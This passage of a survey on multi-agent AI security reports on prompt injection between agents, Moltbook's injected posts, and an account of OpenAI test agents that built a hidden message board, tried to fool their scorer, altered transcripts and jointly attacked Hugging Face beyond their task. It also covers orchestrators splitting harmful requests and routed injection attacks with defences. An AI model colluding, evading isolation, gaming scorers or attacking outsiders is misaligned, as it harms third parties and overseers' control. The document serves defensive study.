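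In one demonstration, these messages looked like requests for clarification. The financial assistant answered them and gradually revealed its standing instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In the other, they led the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user hadn't asked for. The research assistant then delivered the news as expected, and in an ordinary chat window the user would probably have seen only that answer.

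The client had given the remote agent a task, but the remote agent's replies directed the client, making it a confused deputy. Unit 42 stresses that the attack doesn't exploit a flaw in A2A and could work over any protocol in which agents hold a continuing conversation. The team published no success rates and had not seen the technique used in real attacks. Unit 42 is part of a company that sells products to protect AI systems.

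Unit 42 recommends signed cards against impersonation, but notes that they don't help if an attacker takes over a trusted agent. In the demonstration, the research assistant could have had a valid signed card and still done everything it did. Unit 42 therefore also recommends comparing each message with the user's original request and ending the conversation if it strays too far. That might have exposed the share purchase, but it could have missed the questions about the user's interests, which could seem relevant to a request for market news.

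Its strongest recommendation is to require the user's approval for sensitive actions through a part of the application that no language model can influence. The purchase would then have needed the user's consent, whatever the two agents had told each other. Requiring approval for purchases wouldn't have stopped the leak, because it happened entirely in conversation. A builder could limit such leaks by using a separate agent to talk to outside agents and giving it no access to the user's portfolio or earlier messages.

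## Two peer networks outside the laboratory: Moltbook and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Voting, signatures and limits on links protect a peer network only if its builder knows which agents can reach one another. In two cases in 2026, the actual network differed from the one its designers intended. Moltbook looked like a peer network but depended on one central service. At OpenAI, agents that were meant to have no links formed a peer network of about 1,200 members, and many of them used it to attack another company.

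### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, launched in late January 2026. Agents post, and they comment and vote on other agents' posts. A human owner sets up each agent, often with OpenClaw, and writes files that define its personality and rules. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, covers nine days of observation in which the site grew from 149 agents to 27,269.

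To join, an agent installs a set of instructions from the site. Willison highlighted one that tells the agent to fetch another file from moltbook.com about every four hours and follow whatever it contains. Between visits, other agents post new material for it to read. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out, one agent's output becomes another's input, so anyone who can post can attempt an indirect prompt injection. Many OpenClaw agents can also open their owner's files and run commands, so a successful injection could make use of that access.

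### One database behind the peers

Every post, vote and private message on Moltbook goes through the site's database. Agents don't send messages to one another directly, so the network is a star with the site at its centre.

On 31 January, the cloud security company Wiz told Moltbook that a configuration error let anyone on the internet read and change that database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the error exposed login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI's services. Anyone with a token could post as the agent it belonged to. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Moltbook's first repair hid the tokens but still allowed edits. The final repair came just under three hours after Wiz reported the problem. Fortune (2026) covered the exposure on 2 February.

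In a network where agents message one another directly, an attacker who takes over one agent reaches its neighbours first. On Moltbook, however, a single error exposed every account at once, including those of agents that had never exchanged a message. It is unclear from Wiz's account whether anyone misused the flaw before it was fixed, although a second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found it independently.

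The agents also all depend on a central file that they fetch every few hours. Willison warned that the site's owner, or someone who broke into the site, could use it to attack them. Wiz did not report gaining control of that file. Controlling it would probably have been more dangerous than controlling the posts, because agents receive the file as instructions, and the *Mind Viruses* experiments suggest that agents pass on text much more readily when they receive it that way.

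The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz found no limit on registrations and no check that an account belonged to an AI, so the number of peers was weak evidence of the number of independent participants.

### Injected instructions in posts

Simula Research Laboratory's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) found 506 prompt injection attacks in 19,802 Moltbook posts and 2,812 comments from 28 to 31 January. A larger study by 10a Labs, *When Agents Talk* (2026), used a language model to classify 228,684 posts published up to 13 February. The model labelled 18.3% of them harmful, mostly for being insulting or manipulative. It labelled only 1.5% of all posts (3,378) explicitly malicious, including scams, attempts to steal login keys, and commands or add-ons for the reading agent to run. The 18.3%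 figure may be too high, because the model was least reliable on manipulative posts, the largest harmful group.

A few people can produce most of the posts in such a count. In one injection campaign, 1,884 posts imitated system messages to collect votes and followers, more than half of them within a single minute. 10a Labs traced the campaign to two accounts that probably had the same operator. One was called "thehackerman", a name that Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* also lists among the most prolific manipulators. A Simula researcher says in that article that those agents were instructed to behave this way and did not come up with the behavior themselves.

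It is much less clear how many agents obeyed, because 10a Labs measured only what agents could have read. The most direct evidence comes from Zenity Labs, which posted links to its own harmless site. The Decoder reports that more than 1,000 separate agent installations visited the site within a week. This shows that agents acted on strangers' posts, though following a link is a smaller step than running a command.

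Peers sometimes objected. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that enforced norms. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused to broadcast a fake system announcement on a simulated Moltbook. Neither result shows how often an objection stopped another agent from acting.

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that one injection could spread through the whole network, but none of these studies recorded that. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, questions whether agents on the site really interact, since many might be reacting to the same popular posts without engaging one another. If so, an attacker would do better to get one post in front of many readers than to rely on agents passing it along, and the earlier equations for spread between peers would describe Moltbook poorly.

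### Isolated agents with a shared store

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. The intended topology had no links between agents, but they all installed software from the same internal package service, where they could leave text for others to read.

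OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to examine what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

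Agents had made a board like this before. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an agent in a training run on 12 May left a note in the service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages, and restricted what agents could do there. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. They started two boards separately, because the agent that started the main one didn't know about another that was already about five hours old.

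A shared store can link many agents through few connections. If 1,200 agents can each write to it and read from it, they have 2,400 connections to the store. Each agent can then reach the other 1,199, which would take 1,438,800 directed links in a mesh. A diagram that showed only the agents would omit all of these paths between them.

### What the messages did

METR sorted the board's contents by type. The table covers 7 to 13 July and leaves out fragments that METR could not classify.

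| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

The first message on the main board was a request for help with a task that had no valid solution. The benchmark included such tasks by accident. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. A method that got past the scoring software once could work for all of them, so they had a reason to work together.

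A partial hierarchy soon formed, although nobody had put any agent in charge. About ten hours after the board began, its founder gave its notes to an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. That agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active, and recipients often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work that originated with this agent.

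The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could own a shared file, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. For example, one agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After a case of accidental impersonation, some agents began signing their messages, but at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

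The board also kept an agent's findings available after that agent had stopped. Some agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own scores because the results might help the other agents. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time. It adds that some of the coordination may have been more distracting than useful, and that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

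Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject an answer reached that way. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents had taken the idea from the benchmark's published paper, and further discussion did not correct the mistake because they were relying on the same paper. As in the earlier experiments with shared errors, extra links between agents did not give the group an independent source of information.

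### How most of the board joined the attack

On 10 July, an agent posted working Hugging Face login credentials it had found on the internet. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and a second agent reproduced the result and posted it. METR examined 533 agents that were active on the board at the time. The share taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%, though some may have helped only briefly. Several agents coordinated the attack by assigning separate parts of the work to others.

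The rise resembles an infection, but it involved no outside attacker and no self-copying text. A filter that looks only for hostile text from outside would therefore have detected little. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined because they expected it to help the board's research and because they tended to help their peers. They may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they carried this habit over to improvised channels. Its review found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour.

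OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the evidence that many agents were already confident their tasks had no solution.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, but this doesn't show that the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary members stopped too and the attack had produced little the agents could use. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. On 21 July it named its models as the cause, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

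OpenAI staff had already noticed the unplanned link on 27 June, when they connected a security alert to agents using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time.

### Gaps in the record

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of its models. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details. The investigators had nearly all the relevant messages but far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. They caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every alteration METR found was a small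 test.

The inquiry stopped at 13 July, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems afterwards. The tests also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, so it is uncertain how the same agents would behave in ordinary use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its standard product setup made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely, but no outside group has confirmed that figure.

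### Drawing shared storage as a link

Any place that one agent can write to and another can read from is a link between them, whatever its builder intended. The cache in Cline's release process was such a link, and MetaGPT's shared pool of documents is another. A more accurate diagram would have an arrow from every agent that can write to such a place to every other agent that can read from it.

If a builder adds a folder that all four agents in the example can read and change, the pipeline's three links become twelve, as in a full mesh. If only the web reader can write to the folder, most of the new links disappear but the worst one remains, because text from a web page can still go straight to the executor. Letting only the coder write and only the executor read would be safer, because it adds no link that the pipeline doesn't already have.

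Storage also connects agents that never run at the same time. An agent can leave a note for one that doesn't exist yet, so shutting down the first agent does not end its influence. A builder's diagram therefore has to include caches, logs, saved memories and any outside website that agents can both post to and read. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents exchanged files through an external service as well as on the board.

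Giving each agent separate storage removes these links, but it duplicates files and stops agents from sharing them. Where agents need a common store, a builder can test the diagram by having each agent write a harmless marker everywhere it can, then checking which other agents can read the marker.

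## One harmful request given to a star, a chain and a mesh

Sometimes the attacker is the user, and the harmful instruction is the task itself. A single agent that recognises such a request can refuse it. When several agents share the work, each may see only a part that looks harmless.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same harmful requests on a single agent and on groups of agents arranged in a star, a chain and a mesh. The most dangerous arrangement for one kind of task was often among the safest for another.

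### The tasks and the arrangements

The team adapted three existing benchmarks for single agents, keeping the requests and scoring rules the same for every topology:

- BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks on web pages, including phishing, fraud and defamation.
- RedCode-Gen has 160 requests to complete a malicious program, covering eight kinds of malware. A language model judged the code by reading it, without running it.
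- OS-Harm has agents operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The team used 44 of its misuse tasks, including harassment and forged identity documents.

The researchers also gave the agents 42 ordinary browser tasks, 50 coding tasks and 50 desktop tasks. The agents' prompts contained no safety instructions, so any refusal came from the model's own training.

The study compares 13 arrangements. Seven vary the roles: a single agent, three stars in which an orchestrator directs one executor, and three stars that divide the tools among two, three or four specialists. Two more connect four specialists in a chain or a mesh. The last four repeat the four-specialist star and mesh but let agents see more of what has already happened.

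In the browser tasks, the four specialists respectively click, fill in fields, scroll and open pages. In the coding tasks, they design, write, review and test a program. Each run ends in one of four ways:

- Planning refusal: the system refuses the request while planning.
- Execution refusal: an agent refuses after another has passed work to it.
- Harmful action: the agents take at least one harmful step but don't finish the task.
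- Harmful task: the agents complete what the user asked for.

The table shows the share of harmful tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed.

| Topology | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star, four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the worst topology for browser tasks, but the best of the three multi-agent topologies for the other two kinds of task. Huang and colleagues had found a more consistent ranking when one agent was faulty, with hierarchies losing the least performance and pipelines the most.

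### What each agent can see

Hagag and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much of the request each agent sees. In the star, only the orchestrator receives the request. The software starts each specialist with an empty conversation, so the specialist sees only one instruction and whatever else the orchestrator adds.

In one browser task, the user asked for an email that impersonated a supplier to obtain confidential project details. A single GPT-4o agent refused. In the star, the orchestrator had one specialist fill in the address, subject and text and another click the send button, and neither specialist refused.

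The coding chain follows the order of an ordinary software project, so a harmful request can reach the programmer looking like a normal specification. Planning refusals fell from 84.4% with a single agent to 8.1% in this chain.

Agents in the mesh can see the whole goal, so any of them can recognise it as harmful. In the browser tasks, the mesh refused at the planning stage 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single agent.

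Real attackers have split up tasks this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a system in which Claude acted as an orchestrator and divided attacks into separate technical tasks for Claude sub-agents. According to Anthropic, the attackers made the tasks look innocent and withheld their full purpose. In the experiment, by contrast, the user made one openly harmful request and the system's own orchestrator split it up.

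### Orchestrators that see the request and still accept it

Limited visibility can explain why a specialist doesn't refuse, but not why the orchestrator refuses less often than a single agent, because the orchestrator and the single agent both read the whole request. The results for different roles, again with GPT-4o, show how much the orchestrator's behaviour changed.

| Arrangement | Browser, planning refusals | Browser, harmful tasks completed | Coding, harmful tasks completed |
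|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 10% | 9.4% |
| One executor, loose plan | 94% | 5% | 14.4% |
| One executor, detailed plan | 90% | 5% | 23.1% |
| One executor, one action at a time | 82% | 3% | 25.0% |
| Two specialists | 40% | 38% | 25.6% |
| Three specialists | 43% | 27% | 23.8% |
| Four specialists | 45% | 31% | 17.5% |

The study's headline figure, a 3.8-fold increase in attack success, is the rise from 10% to 38% in the browser column. It comes from dividing the tools between two specialists, not from comparing a star with a chain or a mesh. (The coding chain had a larger increase, about 4.5-fold, with ordinary performance only two points below the single agent's.)

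Most of the increase came from orchestrators that accepted requests they would have refused if they had only one executor, possibly because choosing among specialists shifts the model's focus to how to do the task. The experiment didn't test that explanation. Small steps alone don't account for the increase, because an executor that performs one action at a time also receives the task in small steps, and that arrangement completed only 3% of the harmful browser tasks.

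*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change in some newer models. The study gave 49 hazardous tasks to six models, first as single agents and then as an orchestrator with one sub-agent that saw only the instruction the orchestrator sent it. Qwen3-Max's refusal rate fell from 57% as a single agent to 18% as an orchestrator, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 41% to 10%. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 rose.

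Full execution rose from 31% to 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 22% to 37% with GPT-5, but fell from 20% to 4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is confounded because the orchestrator's prompt also pressured it to finish the task. Without that pressure, DeepSeek's figure fell to 47%, still above its single-agent rate, while GPT-5's rose slightly to 41%.

The scoring also counts a sub-agent that fully carries out its instruction, even if the orchestrator has removed the harmful part. GPT-5's orchestrator passed on clearly harmful intent in only one of the 49 tasks, so some of the 37% may be harmless work. More direct evidence comes from a further test in which the sub-agent had simulated tools. GPT-5's sub-agent made malicious tool calls in 35% of tasks, DeepSeek's in 65% and Claude's in none.

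Ying and colleagues then told the orchestrator that it would be responsible for whatever its sub-agent did. Full execution fell from 78% to 22% with DeepSeek but rose from 37% to 53% with GPT-5. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 made its instructions look more acceptable, so the sub-agent was less able to recognise them as harmful.

### When the wording changes too

A planner usually rewords the requests it passes on, so a model may comply because of the wording rather than the topology. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*. They wrote 30 harmful requests in two versions, one explicit and one phrased as routine business, and sent them to a model either directly or through a planner. The table shows how often two of their four models complied.

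| How the request arrived | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request, sent directly | 43.3% | 8.9% |
| Reworded request, sent directly | 64.4% | 23.3% |
| Planner's output for the reworded request, sent as an ordinary message | 41.1% | 27.8% |
| Planner's output for the reworded request, presented as already approved | 43.3% | 38.9% |

For GPT-4o mini, the first and last rows are identical even though the rewording raised compliance by 21 points and the planner lowered it by 23. The planner helped only by refusing. GPT-4o mini complied 6.3% of the time when the planner refused and 78.6% of the time when the planner produced steps to follow.

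The experiment used small models without tools, and the absolute rates depend heavily on which model judged the answers. But it supports part of the explanation for the coding chain, that harmful work is harder to recognise when it is described in ordinary professional language. This doesn't require a chain, because a user can reword the request before any agent sees it.

### Topology and visibility changed together

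The star, chain and mesh differed in more than how their agents were linked. The star had five agents, including an orchestrator with no tools of its own, while the chain and the mesh each had four agents and no orchestrator. The specialists in the star also could not see the request, while the agents in the mesh could. A builder could copy the full request into every instruction in a star, or hide it from most agents in a mesh, without changing the links.

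The browser chain may not have been a simple pipeline either. Its order was click, fill, scroll and navigate, but sending an email requires a click after filling in the fields. The study lists the chain's control as "round-robin", so the agents presumably took repeated turns. If so, work could return to agents that had already acted, unlike in the one-way pipelines described earlier.

Systems with the same topology can also differ widely. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested a single agent, three systems with an orchestrator and two without, all running GPT-4o. On RedCode tasks that involved running risky code, the three systems with an orchestrator completed between 53% and 84% of the tasks, and the two without completed 24.5% and 73%. The single agent completed 62.5%, which is within both ranges.

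On SafeArena, a set of harmful web tasks, the single agent completed 46% of the tasks, Magentic-One 33.6%, and a LangGraph system with an orchestrator 16.8%. Magentic-One gives its sub-agents single actions, such as clicking a button, while the LangGraph system gives them larger pieces of work. Arora and colleagues conclude that single actions hide the harmful goal from the sub-agents.

The breakdown of refusals doesn't fully support this. LangGraph's planner stopped 52.4% of the SafeArena runs, while Magentic-One's stopped only 3.1%. In both systems, sub-agents stopped about a third of the runs that got past the planner, so most of the gap between the systems came from the planners. The similar sub-agent rates don't show that context makes no difference, because LangGraph's planner may have removed the most obvious cases and left its sub-agents with harder ones.

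A better test would keep the star and change only whether its specialists see the original request. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a follow-up framework that makes this possible, because it has separate settings for the links between agents and the visibility of the goal.

### Shared memory did not reliably help

The memory experiments come closest to testing the effect of visibility alone. Agents in the private condition see only their own state. With shared memory, they see every agent's past actions, observations and reasoning, which should often reveal the purpose of the work.

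| Tasks and topology | Harmful tasks completed, private memory | Harmful tasks completed, shared memory | Ordinary tasks completed, private memory | Ordinary tasks completed, shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31% | 33% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| Browser, mesh | 7% | 8% | 81.0% | 97.6% |
| Coding, star | 17.5% | 23.8% | 48% | 38% |
| Coding, mesh | 20.6% | 15.0% | 54% | 62% |
| Desktop, star | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
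| Desktop, mesh | 13.6% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |

Shared memory made only the coding mesh safer. Execution refusals stayed at 2% in the browser star and fell from 31.9% to 25% in the coding star. Because shared memory did not increase refusals in either star, missing context was probably not the main reason that star specialists complied.

However, an agent that sees a long history but not the user's request may have to work out the purpose from many small steps, and the history may also help it continue the task. The results are therefore evidence against giving agents more history as a safety measure, but not against showing them the goal.

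### The cost in ordinary performance

In the browser tests, the mesh completed the fewest harmful tasks but also the fewest ordinary ones, 81.0% compared with 97.6% for the star, 95.2% for the chain and 92.9% for the single agent. Its weaker general performance is probably not the main reason it completed fewer harmful tasks, because shared memory raised its ordinary completion rate to 97.6% while its harmful completions rose by only one task.

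In the coding tests, the single agent completed 58% of ordinary tasks, the chain 56%, the mesh 54% and the star 48%. A builder comparing only these figures would see little difference between the single agent and the chain, but the chain completed over four times as many harmful tasks.

The desktop results give little evidence of whether using several agents reduces performance on ordinary tasks, because the single GPT-4o agent completed only one of the 50 and the multi-agent systems completed none. Hagag and colleagues note that many of the harmful desktop tasks were easier than the ordinary ones.

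### How much weight the differences can bear

The desktop percentages come from only 44 harmful tasks, of which the single agent completed two, the star four, the mesh six and the chain seven. The chain's true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 29%, and the single agent's from 1% to 15%. These ranges overlap, so the desktop results aren't enough to rank the four setups.

The largest differences elsewhere are harder to attribute to chance. In the browser, the star completed 31 tasks and the mesh seven. In coding, the chain completed 68, the mesh 33 and the star 28. But the gaps between the star and the mesh in coding, and between the mesh and the single agent in the browser, are small.

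The order also depends on counting only completed tasks. If a single harmful action is enough for a task to count, the desktop chain and the single agent tie at 10 of 44 tasks, followed by the mesh with nine and the star with seven. The single agent started at least as many harmful desktop tasks as any of the groups but completed fewer.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. Language models judged the runs, and two researchers reviewed the cases that a second automated check had flagged. The team then examined a tenth of the remaining records and disagreed with 7% of the judgements. It corrected those, but a similar share of the unchecked records may still be wrong.

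### Newer and better-trained models

In the browser tests, the choice of model mattered more than the topology. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that each of the five other models completed.

| Model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
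| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% |

GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any of the 13 arrangements. The study reports that it completed 0% of the harmful coding tasks when roles were divided, but the full results include two completed tasks out of 160 in the chain and one in a mesh whose agents could see their own reasoning. When models refuse this reliably, the tests can show almost no difference between topologies.

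Results from the two weaker models show that the mesh isn't dependable protection. Qwen3-VL completed twice as many harmful browser tasks in a mesh as it did alone. Llama 70B did slightly worse in the mesh than in the star. An agent that sees the whole goal still has to recognise it as harmful and be willing to refuse.

GPT-5.4 did less well on the desktop, where it completed 11.4% of harmful tasks (five) both alone and in the chain, and 6.8% (three) in both the star and the mesh. It was also better at ordinary desktop work alone and in the chain (42% and 40%) than in the star and the mesh (22% and 28%), so the lower rates of harm may partly reflect lower ability. Its highest completion rate for harmful tasks, 15.9%, came from stars with a single executor.

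### Attacks and safeguards left out of the comparison

The experiments test only a malicious user, not compromised agents or instructions planted in outside content, like the false error that misdirected Magentic-One's orchestrator. Showing every agent the user's goal may help them refuse a harmful request. Visibility could have the opposite effect in the untested cases, because showing every agent all the material in a task exposes more of them to planted text.

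The study also left out monitors, filters and other added safeguards, some of which *ORBIT* tests. An automated monitor and a "guardian" agent, which both check individual actions, reduced a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points in one coding test. They gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded, and none of the four defences in *ORBIT* worked against every kind of attack.

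## How an attacker's position in the network affects success

Two studies from December 2025 examined how an attack's success depends on where it starts and where its target is, and their results differ on how much distance protects the target. When planted text told each agent to pass it on, the attack's chance of success fell by roughly 5% to 8% with each further agent. When private data spread through ordinary conversation, each further step cut leakage by about half with one model but only by about a sixth with another.

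### Planted text with a planned route

*Tipping the Dominos* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls only outside material, such as a web page or a collection of code. The attacker can't contact the agents or read their messages, but knows the topology, for instance because the software is open source. An edge agent, one that reads outside material, picks up text the attacker has planted there. The target is another agent, usually several steps away, that can visit websites or run commands.

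The team first tried two existing attacks, which worked on single agents in 37% to 77% of attempts but never got a multi-agent system to take a harmful action such as deleting a file. In the case the team examined, the hostile text misled the browsing agent but did not reach the other agents.

The TOMA attack follows a planned route through the topology and includes a message for each agent on it, worded to suit that agent's job. In one example, a browsing agent reports what looks like a subtask, and a supervisor gives it to a planner. The planner decides the work requires deleting a file, and a file manager deletes it.

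### Success in five topologies

The researchers built a tree, a chain, a star, a ring and a mesh in each of three frameworks, Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all now superseded. Some attacks were meant to make an agent visit an irrelevant web page, and others to make it run a destructive command. Success rates ranged from 40% to 78%, and a later version of the paper gives the same range. The table averages the results over frameworks and models. Its step counts come from the paper's descriptions of the layouts.

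| Topology | Steps from entry to target | Irrelevant page visited | Destructive command run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 67% | 61% |
| Tree | about 4 | 65% | 57% |
| Ring | 3 or fewer | 61% | 53% |
| Chain | 6 | 59% | 49% |
| Mesh | 2 or more | 55% | 48% |

Attacks succeeded less often as the route grew longer, from the star to the tree to the chain. The ring and the mesh don't fit this pattern. Liang and colleagues suggest that the central agents of stars and trees pass text on directly, while chains and meshes give it more chances to be diluted or filtered out.

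The mesh had the most alternative routes and the lowest success rate, although a mesh is the easiest topology to infect in epidemic models. However, TOMA has to get an instruction to one particular agent, rather than infect as many as possible. The mesh also wasn't fully connected, because its entry agent had a link to only one other agent. The chain had seven agents and the mesh had ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links.

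The choice of model mattered slightly more than the topology. Averaged over everything else, the attack succeeded 50% of the time with GPT-4o, 57% with DeepSeek-R1 and 66% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### What each extra step cost the attacker

The study doesn't report success rates by number of steps, but its results allow a rough estimate. In a separate test, the edge agent passed on the planted instruction in 76% of attempts on average. The complete attack succeeded in 64% of attempts in the star and 54% in the chain, averaged over both goals. These figures suggest that once the edge agent had passed the instruction on, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time in the star, where two more agents had to cooperate, and 71% in the chain, where six did. That is a success rate of 92% to 95% per agent. Making the route three times as long lowered the overall success rate by only about ten points.

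Another comparison suggests that a longer route reduces an attacker's success only slightly. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a six-agent system, where attacks through messages from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time and attacks that spread through the system succeeded 28% of the time. The two groups used different techniques, so the comparison is only suggestive.

TOMA doesn't look for the shortest route. It chooses one with a model in which every agent has a contamination level between 0 and 1. If *m* is the average level of the agents that write to agent *i*, then in each round

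*T<sub>i</sub>*(new) = *T<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *T<sub>i</sub>*) × *m*<sup>*p*</sup>

where *p* is greater than 1, so that weak contamination counts for less. With *p* at 1.4, a clean agent that hears from one fully contaminated agent and three clean ones rises to 0.14 in the first round. A clean agent that hears only from a fully contaminated one rises straight to 1. The model therefore predicts that clean neighbours protect an agent and that distance along a one-way chain doesn't.

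In a test without planned routes, the researchers measured how closely each agent's output matched the original instruction, on a scale up to 1. In the chain, the score fell only from 0.98 at the first agent to 0.90 at the seventh, which is close to the model's prediction.

The model scores a route by adding up the contamination levels of its agents, with each level multiplied by 0.9 for every step from the entry. Longer routes tend to score higher because their sums have more terms. In a ten-agent example, the model picked a six-step route although a shorter one existed.

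The benefit of this route planning is doubtful. When the team picked routes at random, the attack's success rate in the chain fell from 54% to about 12%. But a chain has only one route from its first agent to its last, unless the text doubles back, so picking at random should have made no difference. Something other than the choice of route probably differed between the two tests.

### A defence that assigns trust by position

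Liang and colleagues also propose a defence, T-Guard, which trusts an agent less the more exposed it is to a suspicious one. It works in three stages:

1. A checker takes a screenshot of the page that an edge agent has read, extracts and summarises the text, and compares this summary with the agent's own. A poor match raises an alert.
2. The software simulates how contamination would spread from the suspicious agent. Each agent's trust is 1 minus its simulated contamination.
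3. The software picks an agent next to the least trusted one as a guard and restricts it according to its contamination. Above 0.8, it blocks the agent completely. Between 0.5 and 0.8, it allows only low-risk actions, and at lower levels it just keeps a log.

T-Guard reportedly blocked 94.8% of attacks in 1,000 runs on Magentic-One with GPT-4o, with rates ranging from 91.8% in the ring to 97.4% in the mesh. These figures include attacks that would have failed without the defence. T-Guard lowered the average attack success rate from 48.4% to 5.2%, so it stopped about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

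It is also unclear how much of this protection came from assigning trust by position. The first-stage checker detected about 94% of planted instructions by itself, and the study doesn't report how many attacks got through with only one part of T-Guard switched on. The checker wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless material, which could lead the software to restrict an uncompromised agent.

The check looks for a mismatch between a page and an agent's account of it. It might therefore miss the false error message that misled Magentic-One's orchestrator, because the web agent reported that message accurately. In the prototype, each agent also looks up the restrictions in a shared file and applies them to itself. A compromised agent might ignore them unless software outside the language model does the checking.

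### Private data that leaks through conversation

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how personal details pass from one agent to another. In their test, MAMA, the attacker is one of the agents and has to learn the details from what its neighbours write. In OMNI-LEAK, by contrast, the attacker was an outsider and the data left by email.

Only the target agent receives a private document, such as an invented adoption certificate with a name, a date of birth and a reference number. All the agents then discuss a harmless question about that kind of document, such as what the reference number is for. In each round, every agent reads its neighbours' latest responses, updates its own, and keeps up to 100 words of notes. The target has instructions to be careful with sensitive information. The attacker has instructions to ask questions and collect every kind of detail,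 with no mention of theft, because models often refused when told openly to steal.

After up to ten rounds, the researchers counted how many of 104 private details appeared in the attacker's final message or could be inferred from it. They tested six topologies with four to six agents, varied the positions of the attacker and the target, and ran each arrangement three times. The table gives average leakage with six agents.

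| Topology | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Star with outer ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Ring | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

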